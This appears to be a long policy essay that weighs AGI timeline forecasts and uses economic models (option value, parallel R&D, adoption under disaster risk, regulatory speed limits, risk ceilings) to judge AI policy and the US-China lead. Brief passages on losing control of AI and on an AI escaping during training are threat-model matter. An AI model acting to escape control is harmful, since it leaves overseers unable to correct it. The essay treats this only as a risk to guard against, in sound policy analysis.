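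Benchmark scores are fairly easy to forecast a year ahead because the test stays the same, recent scores form a trend, and companies are trying hard to raise them. Effects on society are harder to forecast because they depend on more steps. Suppose a model can do a clerk's job, but five other things must happen before it replaces any clerks, such as building a product, getting legal approval and reorganising the office. If each has an independent 80% chance of happening on schedule, there is only a 33% chance that all five will, so a forecaster who correctly predicts what the model can do can easily be wrong about when it will replace clerks.

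In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster with an unusually good record compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. His example of the slow discharge is driverless cars, whose operators face new regulations in city after city. Revenue is a partial exception, since customers began paying for AI faster than even enthusiasts expected.

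Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that general ability is hard to forecast for a different reason. Models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can join the two sets of scores into a long trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by timing human experts on tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long a task can take an expert before the model's success rate falls below a chosen level.

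Forecasters can extrapolate from the long trend in time horizons, but they also need to know what horizon AGI would require. The AI Futures Project relied on time horizons in its earlier forecasts but later concluded that perhaps no finite horizon would show that AI could replace a company's programmers.

### Errors in both directions

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest dated forecasts of this kind. He noticed that coal production kept doubling, generalised this into a law of acceleration, and applied the law to human thought. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his 1909 prediction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The prediction was wrong. AI was improving quickly by 2025, but Adams deserves little credit for the date because coal production contains no information about AI.

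Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, made the opposite mistake. He argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of the population, though he called this figure notional. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising. An S-curve was a sensible choice, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, but Modis couldn't tell from the early data where it would level off.

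Forecasts about AI have the same mixed record. Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by the end of 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In a 1972 poll that the researcher Donald Michie took at a London lecture series, described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents correctly thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Few people would now call that absurdly early, but nobody can judge it yet, and even in 2029 one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 50% was the right number.

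Sceptics' forecasts have recently been least accurate in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2023, AI researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

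Two years later, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027. They gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). In June 2025 the institute's president had said, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of code and that several programs checked every step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote that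 a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, now thinks AI may bring forward breakthroughs that scientists expected to take decades, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in December.

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the panel's estimate may have been reasonable. But forecasters have made other errors in the same direction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models take only months to master tests that researchers meant to be difficult for years.

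One company's claim was more accurate than the experts' median forecast. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeframe of 12 to 18 months. Other companies solved it first, a couple of months after that period ended, so dismissing the statement as marketing would have been a larger mistake than believing it.

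### From proofs to productivity

By late 2026, AI could help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, but American productivity figures had not shown a comparable jump. The ability may be narrow. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

A moderate effect would also be slow to appear in the statistics. If AI made a tenth of all work 20% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 2%. Spread over four years, that is half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily confuse with ordinary variation. The absence of a jump is therefore good evidence that an economic revolution hasn't already happened, but weak evidence about the next two years.

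Gains can shrink even within a single AI company. When METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

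### What researchers expect

Surveys avoid relying on one person's judgement, but people who are experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting it. The table below gives the year by which each group thought there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would exist.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI specialists, many from two small conferences | 2040 | about 27 |
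| 2016 | Authors at major AI conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Machine learning researchers | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Authors at major AI conferences | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | LEAP's experts | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 24 |

The earliest figure comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the 2019 figure from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The groups surveyed and the definitions used differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much. Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed widely, and a few gave such late dates that the mean year was 2081, four decades after the median.

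Grace and colleagues asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes those surveys easier to compare. The forecast date moved by one year between the first two surveys and by 13 years between the last two, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

Wording made an even larger difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every job. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The format of the question also mattered. Researchers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when they named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave a probability for a given year.

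The newest large survey is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the institute ran in April and May. Both experts and superforecasters give an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 moves the experts' 50% date from 2050 to roughly 2057.

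Estimates can go out of date quickly. The same expert panel's median forecast was that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known short timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research in 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had already moved his median estimate to 2028 by then. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it the most likely single year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when many of the other possible dates are late, so even Kokotajlo didn't think the 2027 date would probably be met.

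In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. By April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario. The group had been about right on the gap between American and Chinese models, but wrong to predict that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026.

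Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's findings on Anthropic with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Forecasters should change their minds when evidence changes, and the group deserves credit for publishing its errors. But the size of the changes suggests that its individual forecasts were too narrow. In August, the group was encouraged that three methods of predicting automated coding gave similar dates. The same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Less than three months later, METR's findings implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even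 the group's most aggressive model.

The November forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, but METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Work that would have taken four years at the old pace would take about three years at the low end and 16 months at the high end. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the estimate.

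### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini explain why better data has not settled these disputes. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will transform society, and "skeptics". They argue that the two camps mostly disagree about history and technological change, and less about how AI works. Any position has to answer three questions:

1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people recognise it if it were?
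2. How far into the future can anyone project a trend?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

The third depends on whether each discovery makes the next one easier, which would speed up progress, or whether the easy discoveries run out, which would slow it. Fisher and Severini cite one estimate that research productivity across many fields halves about every 13 years, which fits the second possibility.

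A good example is Modis's long argument with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, and both men accept that individual technologies follow S-curves. Kurzweil thinks a new technology always takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential, while Modis thinks overall progress will level off too. They could not settle this disagreement by collecting more data of the same kind.

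Expert surveys may have the same problem. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning in 2014 and used surveys instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the respondents had absorbed similar assumptions. People who think AGI is a silly topic are also less likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Both effects are plausible, though Fisher and Severini don't measure them.

Fisher and Severini are more convincing about forecasts for 2060 than about forecasts for 2028. Lifland and colleagues changed their dates because of a measurement, not because their view of history had changed. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. That is direct evidence that new tools have outpaced new obstacles at one company for one year. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.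 Projecting the trend for another decade still requires the kind of assumption that Fisher and Severini describe.

The mathematical results weaken only part of the sceptics' case. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI will not surpass people at tasks where nobody can say clearly what a good outcome is, because it will learn those tasks by copying people. A computer can check a proof, so success in mathematics doesn't refute him. Progress in management, where good decisions are much harder to identify, would be a better test.

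### Forecasts that change what they predict

AI forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling because they attract money, as in Collingridge's hedging circle. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

METR's findings complicate this explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a sudden increase in spending on chips can't explain it. But earlier investment did pay for the models that now help with the research.

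Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a warning about 2027 leads governments to slow AI down, and nothing terrible happens in 2027, critics will say the warning was wrong. Since August, the AI Futures Project has therefore forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. It also estimates that a legal waiting period would delay its milestones by two to five months. Forecasts are more useful when they include such estimates, so policymakers should ask for a separate set of dates for each policy they are considering.

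### Dates that nobody can miss

A forecast is hard to test if nobody agrees on what would count as success, as Belsunces Gonçalves complains about AGI. This is a problem even for the Riemann hypothesis, which has an exact statement. LEAP asked whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem, and Claude surely did at least the latter.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) counts a proof only if the AI works on its own and the proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 14 forecasters gave a median of December 2033, with about a 39% chance before 2030 and a 25% chance after June 2046. The Riemann proof doesn't meet this standard, because Alpöge guided Claude and released code instead of a conventional paper. The Clay Institute won't pay its prize until mathematicians understand and broadly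 accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). The same proof can therefore count as a success, a failure or an open case, depending on the definition.

Companies' own dates raise the same issue. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It could announce success after a very modest advance. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes testing whether AI could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as people do now. Anthropic had not reached that point by October 2026, when its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

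LEAP defines AGI more precisely. It must be commercially available, outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard for ability, since their AI must beat top experts at virtually all tasks, yet they expect it much sooner. Different definitions therefore can't explain why the two groups' dates are so far apart.

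### A range instead of a date

The evidence supports a probability distribution over dates, and it has to be a wide one. A rough version for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work might give equal weight to LEAP's experts and to Lifland and colleagues. The experts' answers suggest perhaps a 3% chance before 2028 and 20% by 2039. The midpoint of the other group's range is 50% before 2028, and suppose that group is 95% sure by 2039. The combined forecast is then:

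- before 2028: about 26%
- from 2028 to 2039: about 31%
- later or never: about 43%

The equal weights are arbitrary. If Lifland and colleagues get only a quarter of the weight, the chance before 2028 falls to about 15%. LEAP's experts answered before the mathematical breakthroughs and METR's report, so they might now give earlier dates. But no reasonable weighting of these sources justifies treating 2027 as certain or ignoring it.

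These probabilities are for when an ability will exist. Dates for its effects also need to allow time for adoption, which may take weeks for a new coding tool and most of a decade for a drug that must pass clinical trials.

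## What a true deadline would justify

Suppose forecasters agreed on a date for dangerous AI and were right. Society would know when it had to be ready, but it would still have to choose whether to commit to one path now, wait to learn more, or try several at once. Economists have studied such choices since at least the 1950s, in problems as different as designing fighter aircraft and preserving wild land.

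### What waiting is worth

If a decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more about its consequences, the chance to decide later has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea, and the French economist Claude Henry published it independently in the same year. Collingridge wanted planners to protect this option value.

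OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that farmland would be worth 100 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 40 in the first period. In the second it will be worth 260 if scientists find valuable plants there and 20 if they don't, with even odds. The government's choices are then worth:

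- clear the forest now: 100 + 100 = 200
- preserve it for good: 40 + half of 260 + half of 20 = 180
- wait for the scientists, then decide: 40 + half of 260 + half of 100 = 220

Waiting is better than either clearing the forest or preserving it permanently, because the government can later keep the forest if the plants are valuable and farm the land if they aren't. Waiting is worth 40 more than permanent preservation, and this difference is the option value. Clearing is worth 20 more than permanent preservation, so an analyst who compared only those two would clear the forest and lose the option.

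Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this argument assumes people will learn something while they wait. It doesn't assume that they dislike risk. If nobody surveys the forest, waiting is worth at most 180, and the government should clear it. Someone who wants to delay AI to gain better knowledge should therefore be able to say who will learn what during the delay.

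Option value also varies a lot in size. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

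### A rule for committing

The inequality at the start put all the costs of commitment into a single term, *C*. Option value is a reason to split it. Let *p* be the probability that the deadline is real, *d* the amount by which committing now cuts the chance of being unready, and *L* the loss from being unready. Let *h* be the extra harm that the chosen path does, and *V* the option value that society gives up by choosing it. Society should commit if

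*p* × *d* × *L* > *h* + *V*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *d* is 0.2, *h* is 6 and *V* is 5. If the deadline has a 50% chance of being real, committing gains 10 and loses 11, so society should hold off. At 70%, committing gains 14 and still loses 11, so society should commit. The decision changes at 55%, so a better forecast would be worth getting in this case.

Suppose that other paths would do nearly as well, so that *d* is only 0.1. Even if the deadline were certain, the gain would be 10, which is less than 11, so the deadline would not justify the commitment. Advocates of the industry-led path therefore need to show how much worse the alternatives would do, but most of them put far more effort into arguing about the date.

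The terms of a commitment matter too. If a law exempting AI companies from some rule expired after a year, *V* might fall from 5 to 1. The total would be 7, and the exemption would be worthwhile even at *p* = 0.5. A deadline can also justify giving companies control of one decision but not another. Faster permits for data centres might well help a country be ready by 2028, but it is hard to see how weaker safety tests would.

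### Why urgency can favour several paths

A government short of time may do better to back several approaches than to pick one. If three independent approaches each have a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

The economist Richard Nelson developed this argument for the American air force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) retells a worked example from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper. The air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. A prototype has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which would take another $50 million and 20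 months to develop. Otherwise, development would take another $100 million and 50 months. The air force tests its prototypes at the same time and then develops the best one.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million | Total if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148m | $670m |
| 2 | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $139m | $596m |
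| 3 | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137m | $556m |
| 4 | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140m | $535m |
| 5 | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146m | $527m |
| 6 | $112.3m | 41.4 months | $154m | $526m |

In Nelson's example, two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. He supposed that each month of delay cost $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. If a month cost $10 million, the best number would be six, so greater urgency is a reason to pay for more paths here.

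Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype, drop it if it turned out badly, and start again, up to three times. This would cost only $80.4 million on average but take almost 66 months. The plan is sensible for someone with plenty of time, so it is odd that people who believe a deadline is close so often want to back a single approach.

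The 94% figure holds only if the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw defeats all three, and that each otherwise has a 75% chance of success. Each approach still succeeds 60% of the time, but the chance that at least one does falls to 79%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to seven techniques for making AI safe and seven ways they can fail. If every technique fails under the same conditions, using all seven gives no more protection than using one. Several AI companies may likewise amount to little more than one path if they build similar models, train them in similar ways and share the same picture of the future, as Collingridge warned.

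A worse problem arises when Nelson's argument is used to defend a race between laboratories. A bad prototype costs the air force some money, and one good design is enough. With dangerous AI, a single failure may be catastrophic. If three laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Parallel work is still a good way to look for methods of controlling AI, but it raises the risk when laboratories run systems that nobody can yet control.

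### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found conditions under which a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly, even though delaying it seems to sacrifice more.

In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but every year without one makes it less likely.

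A sector should switch once the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster strikes in the coming year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck, times the loss if it is stuck. The sectors that would do the least damage should therefore switch first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up once people are fairly confident that there will be no disaster.

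Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce it in every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, the best plan takes almost 60.

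Faster growth lengthens the wait for two reasons. It makes the technology more powerful, so a disaster does more damage. It also moves more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of that benefit.

This holds only if the damage after a disaster would be greater than what the technology produces. For sectors with smaller potential damage, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even with large damage, the effect takes time to appear. With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives a best level of adoption after 20 years of about 5% of sectors for the faster technology and 3% for the slower one. After 40 years, the best level is about 30% for the faster technology and 78% for the slower one. So the model is a poor guide to responding to a deadline two years away.

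The long waits also come partly from slow learning. In the example, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 8%. People in the model learn only by waiting, and they learn at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. If researchers could discover the main dangers in three years of careful testing, a wait of 40 years would be much harder to defend. The model also covers only the adoption of AI, not its development, and an AI that escaped during training could do harm before any sector adopted it.

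The finding about companies depends less on these assumptions. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly, and they may adopt it first in the wrong places. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If that is too difficult, a government could ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

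The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, because a court knows what happened. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but much weaker for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue.

### Speed limits and risk ceilings

Later economists have dropped some of these assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes a realistic level of risk aversion and concludes that a government acting for everyone's benefit would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. But simply declining the technology makes sense only if the government believes nobody else will build it.

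Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a company that learns by doing, because it can learn more from a larger system, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than its regulator and may care less about harm to others.

They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives, while the company can choose to go slower. Of all the rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one that a regulator would always have reason to stick to later. A fixed date for lifting the cap would prevent the regulator from using what it learned in the meantime. However, a rule that does best in the worst case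 may not do best on average. The model also has only one company and no foreign competitor.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes a rival, though only as a fixed limit on delay. A regulator makes two promises. It will keep the risk of losing control of AI below roughly 1% a month, and no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Whether it can keep both depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan takes a rough value from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, and the sum then runs as follows:

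1. At full speed, a laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. With the permitted delay, it has 30 months.
2. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times.
3. If all the laboratory's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The whole job would take about 17 months.

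On these numbers there is time to keep both promises, and even research only 57% as productive could in theory be enough. But the laboratory also has to develop the model. Gan proposes spending the delay on safety first and then repeating the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety.

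If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Full speed leaves a 75% chance, though that figure comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example and is not a measurement, and 8% is still a dreadful risk. The plan also needs lessons from early models to remain useful for later ones, which is doubtful if Bostrom is right to expect the most useful safety work just before deployment. Still, a country could fully accept the rival deadline and have no reason to go at full speed. The time a rival needs to catch up limits how long the leader can delay, but the leader can choose how to use that time.

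### When waiting is itself irreversible

People who want to commit now can reasonably reply that waiting may also close off options. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change: a government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too.

The rule can account for this if *V* is calculated rather than assumed. Suppose the probability is still 70%, with *L* at 100, *d* at 0.2 and *h* at 6. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the deadline was real, and that committing a year from now would work as well as committing today. Society would then commit only if the deadline was real, so *V*, the value of the option, is 0.7 × (20 − 6) = 9.8. Committing today would gain 14 but lose 6 + 9.8 = 15.8, so society should wait.

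But suppose a year's delay would cut *d* from 0.2 to 0.15, because a competitor would have signed up many of the customers by then. The option is then worth only 0.7 × (15 − 6) = 6.3. The cost of committing today falls to 12.3, and society should commit. If the delay would close off the path completely, the option is worth nothing. In this example, waiting makes sense only if a year's delay reduces the path's effectiveness by less than about an eighth.

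A window for action can close because a rival has locked in its own choice, for instance by signing up foreign governments that would then be reluctant to switch. It can also close because institutions are slow to build. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws takes years. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will therefore probably finish too late.

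Both sides can call each other's path irreversible, and strictly speaking both are right. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that time runs in one direction, so in a sense every loss is irreversible. A more useful question is how hard each choice would be to undo. Congress could quickly repeal a 60-day waiting period if enough members agreed, while a country might need years to regain a lost lead in AI, if it could do so at all.

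Who waits also matters. If Congress waits while companies keep building, its choices narrow, because investment and customers move to the industry-led path. A legislature that wants to keep its options may therefore have to act early, for instance by requiring companies to report what they are training, so option value doesn't clearly support leaving companies alone.

### Policies for short and long timelines

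Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, raised the practical problem in his newsletter in March 2025. He thought powerful AI might well arrive by 2027 but was uneasy about policies that would look foolish if it didn't. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, listed the "no regret" measures he had supported until then, which he thought would help whether powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

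- independent organisations to test AI
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip factories and power stations
- stronger security at AI companies

He concluded that these would almost certainly not be enough if the short timelines were right. He also considered extreme security at the laboratories, mandatory testing of models before release, and loud public warnings about particular dangers. He called these extra measures "regretful actions" because each could backfire if AI came later. Staff might abandon security rules that made their work miserable, testing would slow development, and officials might ignore the next warning if nothing came of the first.

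Some of the measures listed as harmless could do harm. Chip factories and power stations help a country keep its lead, but they also speed up AI, so they could bring a danger deadline closer. They would also lose money if demand for AI collapsed. Independent testing and economic monitoring are more likely to be useful on any timeline.

A measure also isn't wrong just because people might regret it. Suppose that mandatory testing causes a loss of 2 whenever AI arrives, and prevents an expected loss of 10 if AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of such an early arrival is above 20%. The rough combination of forecasts given earlier put that chance at 26% with equal weights, and at 15% if Lifland and colleagues got only a quarter of the weight. Two people could therefore reasonably disagree about testing based on the same forecasts.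 If such AI then arrived in 2040, testing would have been insurance that turned out not to be needed.

People can act without first deciding which timeline is correct. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that for most people the debate between short and long timelines is the wrong frame. Someone who takes both seriously can make preparations that need few resources in case the technology arrives late, and add a few resource-intensive precautions in case it arrives early.

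Winter and Bullock have the most developed plan for preparation. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very freely on the government's ability to regulate later. They want companies to report on their models, auditors to check the reports, legal protection for employees who reveal dangers, and public agencies that can test models themselves. They also want rules that officials can update. California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for DeepSeek-R1's base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have changed it much faster.

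Most of this would be useful whether AGI came in 2028 or 2045, and if progress stalled, the main loss would be public money. But if building a capable agency takes years, one started now will not be ready for a danger in 2027. Reports and audits also don't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model unless somebody has the power to act on them. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger rules may become necessary if the danger is imminent.

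One way to prepare for that is to pass the stronger rules early but have them apply only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law could require companies to pause before using a new model for AI research once such models had tripled the speed of that research. Congress would then not have to write a law in the middle of an emergency if AI progress was fast, and the rule would stay inactive and impose very little burden if progress was slow. But this requires someone to be able to measure the speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn ranged from 1.3 to 3 times.

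## Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

Gan assumed that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. Amodei also thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In a September essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that lead. So the size of the lead matters, as does whether Chinese companies, which learn a great deal from American models, would keep their present pace if those models improved more slowly.

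### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier of this index, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Several newer measures show a narrower gap. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models matched closed American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Those Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on METR's time horizons. Mozilla advocates for open models, as Tom's Hardware notes in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI also finds a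 four-month gap between open and closed models in 2026, but this isn't quite a comparison of China with America.

Mozilla also estimated that the time horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If that had continued, open models would have taken the lead in about a year. But in the latest scores on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. In early September the best open model trailed by only about three points, though the firm has since changed its tests.

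Public scores probably understate the lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk adds two months for this.

All these figures measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese models do now. Someone planning a slowdown needs to know how long Chinese companies will take to reach today's American level. The two numbers are the same only if both countries progress at the same steady speed. If American companies have progressed for the past seven months at the doubled speed that METR estimated for Anthropic, Chinese companies working at the old speed would need 14 months to reach today's American level.

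### What more computing power is worth

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published the most direct analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down. It starts with an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months.

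That figure is plausible. If computing power and algorithms together improve 12- to 15-fold a year, the rate given earlier, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 12 to 13 months.

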